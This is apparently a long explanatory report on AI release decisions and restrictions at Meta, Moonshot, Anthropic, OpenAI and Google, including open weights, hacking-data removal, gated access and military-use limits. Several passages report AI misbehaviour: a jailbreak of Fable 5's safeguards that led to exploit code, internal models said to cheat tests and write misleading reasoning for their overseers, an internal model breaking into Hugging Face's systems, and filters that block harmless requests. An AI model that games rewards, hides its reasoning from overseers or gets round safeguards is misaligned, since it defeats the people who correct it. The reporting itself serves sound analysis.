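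A company can try to release a model openly while restricting how competitors sell it. Developers can adapt Meta's Muse Spark Open or build it into their own software for free, but large companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, puts the threshold at $20 million of gross revenue over 12 months, while Lambert gives it as $20 million a month across the whole business. With either threshold, Meta is targeting rival hosts that would otherwise undercut it. Lambert compares the clause to those that other open-model developers use to negotiate a share of hosts' revenue.

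The terms also have a drawback for Meta. Products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, users must accept a list of forbidden purposes, and the conditions cover the model's outputs and anything derived from the model. Lambert thinks this leaves it unclear whether developers can safely use the outputs as training data. He expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations, but he still considers the terms an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back.

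### Meta from Llama to Behemoth

Meta had more to gain from openness than most of its rivals. It earned its money from advertising, so giving away the kind of model that OpenAI sold would not damage its main business. It released the first Llama model in 2023, and Zuckerberg presented the openness of the Llama models as what set Meta apart from OpenAI, which he criticised for becoming more closed.

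Mark Zuckerberg said on a 2024 podcast that Meta would stop releasing its models openly if there were "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and it felt that releasing them would be irresponsible. He did not say what kind of change he meant or how Meta would measure it.

By the summer of 2025, Meta had come under pressure to earn money from something besides advertising. It was offering star researchers pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars and building data centres on a similarly large scale. Its Llama models had also "underwhelmed Silicon Valley", according to Griffin and Wagner (2026) in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*.

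That July, *The New York Times* reported that senior members of Meta's new Superintelligence Lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth, the company's most powerful open model, and developing a closed one instead. According to a TechCrunch article carried by BusinessGhana, Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed its release because it performed poorly in internal tests, and testing reportedly stopped when the new lab started. The group had not made a decision, and Zuckerberg, who controls the company, would have had to approve one.

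A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company's position on open source was "unchanged". The spokesperson said Meta planned to keep releasing leading open models, had never released everything it developed, and expected to keep training both open and closed models. The statement did not address Behemoth. It also did not contradict the report, since a company can train both kinds of model and still switch its best ones from open to closed.

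The anonymous accounts attribute these discussions to Behemoth's disappointing performance and mention no safety reason. This reason for withholding a model has little to do with danger or sales. Once a company publishes a weak model's weights, anyone can measure how weak it is, and the company cannot quietly replace the weights with better ones.

### From Avocado to Muse Spark Open

The closed alternative was code-named Avocado. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported on December 10 that Meta expected to launch it the following spring and might keep it closed to control it tightly and sell access. The sources were unnamed people familiar with the plans. By then Zuckerberg was involved in the group's daily work.

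Meta launched its Muse Spark model on April 8, 2026. Alexandr Wang, whose team had built it in nine months, attributed the decision to keep the weights private to safety tests. Meta was already planning to release a version under an open-source licence, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*. The company admitted that the model trailed its competitors at coding. It let people use every version for free, and started selling access later, after opening an API.

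Meta did not publish any weights from the new series for four months. On August 10 it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that engineers had compressed from about 55 gigabytes to under 20 so that it would run on a personal computer. It was Meta's first open model in more than a year, released under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with few conditions. Meta also promised developers access to the far stronger Muse Spark 1.2, launched a few days earlier, and Wang said the company was preparing to publish that model's weights.

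Zuckerberg published a long essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, the same day. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) describes it as a warning about what happens if a few companies, institutions or governments control advanced AI. In the essay, Zuckerberg rejects as "inherently problematic" the idea that AI is so dangerous that only "an extreme concentration of power" can make it safe. Zuckerberg, who heads a company with one of the largest budgets in the industry, is making the same objection to private weights that Altman raised in 2015.

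But Meta can provide much of what Zuckerberg promised in the essay without releasing the weights. From its own servers, it can offer free versions of its tools to billions of people, a personal agent for everyone, and an auction to set the price of extra computing. Sutskever drew a similar distinction in his 2016 email between sharing the uses of a technology and sharing the technology itself.

On September 2 Meta released Muse Spark 1.3. Wang called it the company's biggest jump in performance so far and said it was ahead of any Chinese model then available. Constantin reported that Meta still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided about 1.3. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) said the company would hold back the model's most intensive reasoning mode until it had finished more safety tests.

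Six weeks later the company kept its promise about version 1.2. It first launched two stronger closed models on October 12, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes as its most capable yet, and offered Muse Wonder through its API. Three days later it published Muse Spark Open, which is based on version 1.2 and has 816 billion weights. Some observers guessed that it was a damaged version of 1.3, because it came out later and scored lower. Lambert thinks 1.2 is much more likely to be the base, since the extra safety training would then have lowered its score by only one point on a widely used index of model performance. Riley also identifies 1.2 as the starting point.

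Meta took about nine weeks to keep its promise. The October release made the predecessor of version 1.3 public but left out version 1.3 itself, which Wang had ranked ahead of every Chinese rival in September. Wang said in October that Meta does not usually open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives.

### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

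Wang's explanations in April and October both refer to safety or security, and Meta also had an obvious commercial interest in each decision. Finding one motive does not rule out the other. A safety researcher and a sales manager can support the same closed release, and an executive may sincerely hold both reasons. The useful test is whether the company would have made the same decision without one of these reasons.

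Outsiders cannot run that experiment, but the two explanations predict different timing, different published evidence, and different treatment of products the company wants to sell.

| Evidence | If safety decided | If revenue decided | What happened at Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the idea of closing arose | After worrying test results | Before the model was finished | Staff discussed a closed model in July 2025; people familiar with Avocado described a plan to sell access that December |
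| What came before publication | A fix for the problem found | A better model to sell | Extra safety training, and the launch of Muse Wonder |
| What the company disclosed | The test, the result and the threshold | General assurances | A statement that the model met its release thresholds, with a full evaluation report to follow |
| How it treated a hosted product | Delays that cost it sales | Prompt launch | It held back one mode of Muse Spark 1.3 for more testing |

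The timing is the strongest evidence against safety as the original reason. Staff were discussing a closed model nine months before Muse Spark's launch, and people who knew the plans linked Avocado to paid access four months before it. Test results on the finished model cannot have caused either. The evidence comes from anonymous sources, but two news organisations reported it separately and the later launch supported it. Safety tests could still have become a sufficient reason in April, even if the company had been leaning towards a closed model for months.

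Some evidence supports this. A downloaded model cannot rely on filters running on the developer's servers, as a hosted model can. In the model card that Lambert quotes, Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training to make it more resistant to misuse without those outside guardrails. If the April version depended on Meta's filters, the company had good reason to do more work before publishing it, which would help explain the six-month gap.

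Extra training would make casual misuse of Muse Spark Open harder, which is worthwhile, but it is a weak defence against anyone determined, as OpenAI's own retraining of gpt-oss had shown. It also would not remove a dangerous ability. The fix Meta described therefore makes sense if its April tests found only that the model was too willing to help, but it would not be enough if they found a dangerous ability. Meta could clear this up by publishing the test results and showing how the open version behaves after hostile retraining.

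The order of the October releases is consistent with both a commercial motive and a judgment about risk. Meta opened its older model only after it had something better to sell, which is close to the strategy in Altman's 2022 email. But a company that judged releases purely by marginal risk would have acted in much the same way. In Meta's own comparison, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding test, behind three Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, which scored 85. On a test of using software tools, it scored 89.2, higher than every other model Meta listed. Overall, Lambert places it behind Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, whose weights were already public, so publishing it probably added little danger. Version 1.3 might have added more if Wang was right that it surpassed every Chinese model.

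The marginal risk of releasing a model and its commercial value both depend largely on how it compares with the models people can already download. A model that outperforms those is riskier to release and easier to sell than one that doesn't. Companies will therefore tend to publish their second-best model whether their motive is safety or profit, and outsiders can't infer the motive from that pattern alone.

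A company's motives are easier to judge when safety and commercial interest favour different decisions. Safety is a poor explanation for withholding a model that is plainly weaker than others already available. A company that gives up revenue by publishing its best model is unlikely to be doing so for money. If a company keeps a model from paying customers as well as from downloaders, it loses sales, which makes a safety reason more believable. However, a limited release can also create publicity and favour important clients.

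In September, Meta delayed the strongest mode of a product it wanted people to use, for safety testing. The delay probably cost Meta little, since the company expected to offer the mode "shortly". Still, it shows that safety testing could hold up a launch even when Meta had a financial reason to go ahead.

The evidence favours a commercial explanation for Meta's decision to build a closed flagship and a mixed one for the timing of the open version. Wang's October statement supports this, because he gave performance as a reason alongside security and based his general rule on how advanced a model is rather than on which tests it fails. Under that rule, Meta's leading model will stay closed even when it passes all of the company's safety tests.

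### Research papers at Google DeepMind

Commercial concerns can also restrict the publication of research. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for staff to publish papers on AI. The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release papers that competitors could exploit or that made its Gemini models compare poorly with others.

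Openness hurt Google unusually badly. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and its rival OpenAI used it to build GPT. One current Google researcher told a newspaper that they could not imagine the company publishing that work now.

Accounts of the disagreement inside DeepMind are mostly anonymous and from one side. Researchers complained that the company now put products ahead of research for the public good, and that being unable to publish damages a scientist's career. A person close to DeepMind replied that the changes to its publication policy would help researchers, who had been frustrated by spending time on papers that would be rejected for strategic reasons. The company said its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. Both sides mostly agree that competition now influences approval, but they disagree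 about whether it is better to tell scientists so at the start.

Most of these restrictions could serve safety or business equally well, since a paper that helps a competitor build a stronger model may also help someone reckless. But one employee said DeepMind blocked a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than rivals, especially OpenAI's GPT-4. Hiding such a result protects Google's reputation but does nothing to protect users, who would be better off knowing.

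The same employee said DeepMind had also blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because it feared the paper would look like retaliation against OpenAI. That decision spared a competitor embarrassment, so the company was not simply suppressing bad news about itself. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security vulnerabilities and said it routinely publishes them under a policy of responsible disclosure, which normally means warning the affected company first. The claim about Gemini rests on one anonymous employee, but it would be strong evidence of a commercial motive if a second person or a document confirmed it.

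### Alibaba's Qwen4-Max

Alibaba built much of its international following by publishing the weights of its Qwen models. Qwen3.8 was among the open models that beat Muse Spark Open at coding. But Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max, a new flagship whose launch Bloomberg reported in November 2026. The company said the model rivalled those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

This was less of a reversal than Meta's, because Alibaba had already kept earlier "Max" models, including Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, on its own servers while publishing others in the same families. Alibaba also sells cloud computing, so it can profit from an open model by renting out the machines that run it and from a closed one by charging for access. The open models attract developers to Qwen, some of whom then have a reason to pay for the closed flagship.

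That account is an inference from Alibaba's business and its pattern of releases. The launch of Qwen4-Max came with no testimony, of the kind reported from Meta and DeepMind, about who inside the company wanted to publish the weights, who objected, or whether safety tests played any part.

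## Removing a capability or limiting who gets it

A company worried about one of a model's abilities can try to weaken that ability, or offer it only to people it trusts, instead of withholding the whole model. Developers have four main ways to do this. Staff who agree that a model is dangerous may still disagree about which to use, because all of them also have drawbacks for honest users.

### Four methods and what they cost

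A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data. A model trained without attack code, for example, should be worse at writing it. But the developer has to choose what to remove before it knows how the model will turn out. If a security firm defending its customers later needs the missing ability, the developer can't easily restore it.

Training the model to refuse is easier to reverse. The developer rewards the model for turning down certain requests but leaves the ability in place. Users can sometimes still reach it with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around the safeguards. Refusals also obstruct honest people, such as the Hugging Face staff investigating the break-in at their company.

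The developer of a hosted model can also block requests with filters. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes filters called classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. Their main drawback is false alarms. If 100 out of every 100,000 requests are harmful, a filter that catches 99% of those and wrongly stops 1% of the rest will block 99 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones.

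Finally, the developer can check who its customers are and give the full capability only to those it approves. Approved users then get fewer refusals, but nobody else gets the full capability, including small organisations that may need it as much as large ones do.

| Method | Main cost | After an open release |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving material out of training | Defenders lose the ability too, and related skills may suffer | Survives, though people can try to train the ability back in |
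| Training the model to refuse | The model turns away some honest users | Anyone can remove it by retraining |
| Blocking requests with filters | False alarms, and usually some monitoring of customers | Gone, since users can run the model without the filter |
| Limiting access to vetted users | Everyone outside the list goes without | Gone, since anyone can download the model |

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights therefore has most reason to work on the training data.

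### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers on October 23, 2026, and promised to publish the weights by November 4. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is Kimi K3 with much more training. As that training went on, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to a set of security exercises in its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and earns rewards for success.

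For the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the general coding tasks. It then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts, testing them on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the usual protections switched on. Each model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives Moonshot's scores for two other open models.

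| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training had raised the score by 57 points, and the cuts reversed only about a sixth of that gain. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3.

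An attacker can also make up for some of the loss by trying again. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, the released model would need four or five attempts to match what the uncut version did in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would probably help less. Even so, partial removal here seems closer to giving the attacker somewhat more work than to taking the ability away.

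The likely reason is that hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A model that can find a bug to fix it can already do much of what is needed to exploit it. Moonshot could delete material labelled as security, but deleting everything from which a model learns how software fails would ruin the model as a coding tool. Removal may work better for dangers that depend on specialised facts, such as laboratory methods for handling a virus. The evidence is mixed, though, since OpenAI found no sign that reducing the biological data for gpt-oss had lowered its biology scores.

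It is harder to measure how much the cuts hurt honest users. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a widely used coding test, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so it was clearly still good at coding after the cuts. But Maier's account includes no coding score for the uncut version, so readers cannot tell whether the cuts made it any worse.

Moonshot defended the release on grounds of marginal risk. It said that it did not want open weights to advance what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. By the company's own figures, the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to below it, so they changed what publishing the weights would add to the tools already available.

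The comparison with closed models is less reassuring because a company can cut off someone who misuses a hosted model. Maier adds that nobody outside Moonshot can check the comparison, because it comes from an internal test. Moonshot also had a political reason to show restraint, because the White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips. Still, it published a with-and-without comparison, which few developers have done, and the figures are not especially flattering.

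### Adult content in ChatGPT

Employees also argue over limits on everyday products. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. The model already had this ability, so OpenAI planned to relax a restriction and rely on age checks to keep children out.

When people objected, Altman replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). There was also a commercial incentive. A study by the investment firm Ark Invest, cited by Fortune (2025), found that adult-focused AI services had taken 14.5% of a market that OnlyFans used to dominate, up from 1.5% a year earlier. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the magazine she thought OpenAI had seen "a strong demand signal from users".

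Some staff and some members of the company's advisory council on well-being and AI objected to the plan, according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'*. One objection was that the age checks did not work well enough. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) put the error rate of ChatGPT's age prediction above 10%. If that rate held for minors, the system would treat more than 100,000 of every million as adults.

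Investors had a different worry, that OpenAI's plan to allow erotica could go as badly as a similar product from Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI had allowed sexual content on its Grok chatbot, which then produced illegal images of child abuse when users asked for them. Even after xAI issued a fix, people could still make sexualised images of real people without their consent. OpenAI's plan did not include images of that kind.

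OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company said it wanted to study the emotional effects of attachment to AI before returning to the idea. The staff who objected got the outcome they wanted. But investors wanted it too, and the company was dropping other side projects that week, so it is hard to tell how much the staff's arguments would have achieved alone.

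Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president in charge of product policy, had spoken out against the feature, according to TechSpot. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI fired her in early January, citing sexual discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI praised her work and said her departure was "not related to any issue she raised while working at the company". The timing makes people suspicious, but it does not show that OpenAI fired her for opposing the feature. Nor does the later decision to drop the feature, since a company can fire someone for an unrelated reason and later come to agree with her.

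### Claude Mythos Preview

Vetting a limited number of organisations is much easier than checking the age of everyone who uses ChatGPT. Anthropic limited access to vetted organisations for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on April 7, 2026 and did not offer to the public. In testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic wrote in the model's *System Card* (2026) that it withheld the model mainly because these skills could help attackers as well as defenders.

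Anthropic gave organisations that maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, whose terms restricted them to cybersecurity work. On Amazon's cloud service, only organisations on an allow-list could use the model. Companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software had priority, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

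Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers so that defenders could repair their software before attackers had an equally good tool. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, noting that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws.

Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophe remained low and said that its decision to restrict the model did not come from its safety framework. The company could act on a danger that the framework did not cover, but it could also have released the model without breaking the framework's rules.

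A limited release gives defenders some time before open models catch up, and the UK's AI Security Institute has estimated how much. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports its finding that on hacking tests, recent open models matched closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the 4-to-7-month gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would have caught up between August and November 2026. The gap is somewhat longer for attacks that take many steps. Defenders still had months to use their advantage, but many organisations take longer than that to update their software. After its later tests of Kimi K3, the institute warned that open models' growing skill at hacking creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder.

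### The June suspension

On June 9 Anthropic released a new model in two versions, in an attempt to give the public most of what the vetted organisations had. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards. It also set Fable's filters to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

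Three days later, at 5:21 pm on a Friday, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both versions for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to tell users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. The order did not cover Mythos Preview or any other Anthropic model. Some reports confuse the models. For example, SiliconANGLE calls both the April model and the suspended one "Mythos" in *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026).

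The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. It reported that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It argued against recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding, because applying that standard generally would halt nearly all new releases.

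Anthropic had an interest in calling the finding minor, and the government never published its own technical case. But the company named the models it had compared, so others can check the comparison. Anthropic again argued from marginal risk, saying that a jailbreak matters little if it unlocks only what weaker models already offer. It later proposed scoring jailbreaks partly by this criterion, along with how many kinds of attack a jailbreak enables, how much effort an attack still takes, and how easily people can find the technique.

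Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which it said blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). 9to5Mac reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on procedures for future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

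The settlement made Fable less useful to ordinary users. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter stopped more harmless requests during everyday programming and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that Fable also blocked basic questions about biology. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, these users lost useful help in exchange for very little extra safety.

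Anthropic has kept the two-version arrangement. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current model as identical to the public Fable 5.2 apart from its safeguards, and available to security teams and biologists who pass a verification process. On a test of scientific work, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to the safeguards. The effect was small on that test but may be much larger for someone whose whole job is in biology or security. A drawback for vetted users is that Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse.

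### GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 gradually because the government asked it to. On June 24, while Fable 5 was still offline, Altman told staff that the model would go first to a small group of partners, two people familiar with the matter told The Information. In a memo the next day, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

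Altman presented the preview to staff as the quickest way to a wide release, and did not tell them the model was too dangerous to release. That framing made sense after what had just happened to Anthropic. SiliconANGLE, citing Reuters, reported that the request came from talks with the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy. Neither OpenAI nor the White House had commented publicly at the time. The wider release followed in July.

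OpenAI first gave the model to a few partners, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had chosen its own partners and set its own terms, while government officials approved OpenAI's individual customers through an unclear process. An employee who supports limited releases might well object to that, because a government can use the same power to favour some companies over others.

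### Whether to release the strongest models at all

By November 2026 some employees doubted that any of these methods would be enough for the next models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. The number of sources shows that the debate is real, but they were anonymous and may have been more worried than their colleagues, so we can't tell from their accounts which side is larger.

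Two developments in particular worried them. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and a more capable model finds more ways to pass by cheating, including by getting around safety rules. Researchers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people checking. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

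If that is right, it weakens the case for every method in this section, because none of them was designed for a model that works against its own developer. Filters and refusals are meant to stop people from misusing a model, and vetting is meant to keep it away from people who might misuse it.

One argument for releasing the models anyway is their benefits. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and other scientists would like the same help. Release also lets outsiders find flaws that the developer missed. They found the gap in Fable 5's safeguards after the company and its testers had spent thousands of hours looking for such problems. The companies also need revenue, but some employees told Axios they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety and had lost touch with how serious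 the risks were.

Keeping the strongest models for internal use would put them out of reach of criminals and hostile governments. The company could still sell products for science or business that draw on these models without letting customers use them directly. This would preserve some of the benefits and much of the income, but it would also leave a few companies with tools that nobody else has. Supporters of open weights have warned about this concentration of power since 2015.

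A model can also do damage without being released, as when an internal OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic for the first time spent 24 hours testing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, to make sure it would not harm the company's systems. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on February 24, six weeks before the outside partners were announced. Anthropic later wrote that it had found problems in its safety processes after using the model internally.

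Some employees conclude that the companies should stop training new models. This is the only option that avoids the risks of internal use, and it would give researchers time to learn to control the models that already exist. Others think the control problem is fixable. If they are right, stopping would give up a great deal for nothing. A company that stopped alone would also fall behind rivals that might be less careful.

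That last objection is much weaker if everyone stops at the same point. On the weekend before the Axios report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits for the whole industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that he suggested perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of about 20. Altman called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

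Companies could all calculate a measure like this in the same way and compare the results. But a model can become much more dangerous without getting much better at predicting text. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3, but its hacking score rose from 33% to 81%, largely because of later training. A limit on perplexity alone could miss such a change. Pachocki's limits would rest only partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), so whether they would catch it depends on what else they include.

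In reply to the employees' concerns, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. That reply addresses the fear of a rushed launch but not of what a model might do before launch. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed the second fear directly, saying that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models.

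The break-in at Hugging Face supports Anthropic on this. An executive could use the same argument to justify releasing a model, on the grounds that withholding it would not remove the danger, while an employee could use it to argue against training the model at all. Anthropic did not commit to either view. It said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

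## Limits on military and surveillance use

Under a use restriction, the model can still do the forbidden task, but the customer has promised not to ask for it. The developer therefore relies on the customer's good faith much more than under a capability restriction.

Both model refusals and contract terms have limited the US government's use of Anthropic's Claude models. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, under a policy that prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls that policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

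A developer must either monitor a customer or trust it to keep such a promise. Monitoring is much harder on a secret government network than on the developer's own servers, because the requests may be classified. Claude Gov includes a tool that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything. Anthropic also cannot read the requests, or change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. Supplying a model on these terms is a little like publishing its weights to a single recipient, because the developer keeps its legal rights but can no longer watch or intervene.

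### Google and Project Maven

In the best-known staff revolt over military AI, Google employees objected to doing the work at all. In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone footage. Google said the technology was for non-offensive purposes and flagged images for people to review. In spring 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter telling chief executive Sundar Pichai that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned.

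In June 2018 Google responded to the protests by telling staff it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Days later Pichai published a set of AI principles, which included a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". This was narrower than the rule the protesters wanted, and Pichai said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

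Google dropped its list of forbidden AI uses in February 2025. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika of Google described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. The new principles committed Google to human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but did not rule out weapons. No customer or court could enforce the 2018 pledge, so Google was free to withdraw it. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI service for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

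### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic had accepted far more military work than Google's protesters would have. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its remaining restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

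Anthropic had different reasons for the two bans, which Amodei (2026) explained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person involved, might eventually prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable for them. He added that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research to improve reliability. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with the technology. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine those records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Better models might resolve the concern about reliability, but they would make the concern about surveillance more serious.

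Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered in January 2026 that its AI contracts permit any lawful use. When he met Amodei on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would have a veto. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, later told the court that the company's leaders had suggested the Pentagon call them in real time when it needed an exception. If that is accurate, the arrangement was poorly suited to an emergency. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

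The dispute worsened after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3 and media reports said Anthropic had raised concerns with the defence contractor Palantir about Claude's role in the operation. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the later appeal. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to how the department had used Claude.

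This episode shows how hard it is to enforce a use restriction on a secret network. During the dispute, Scientific American asked whether Anthropic could maintain its ethical limits once its models were running there. Anthropic could not monitor the Pentagon's use of Claude, so asking a contractor was one of the few ways it could learn about that use. The Pentagon treated Anthropic's question to the contractor as a sign that the company was unreliable.

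At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would either use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions or label it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products might endanger national security. Amodei refused the day before the deadline. He pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude as both essential and a danger.

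On February 27 President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

### How employees responded

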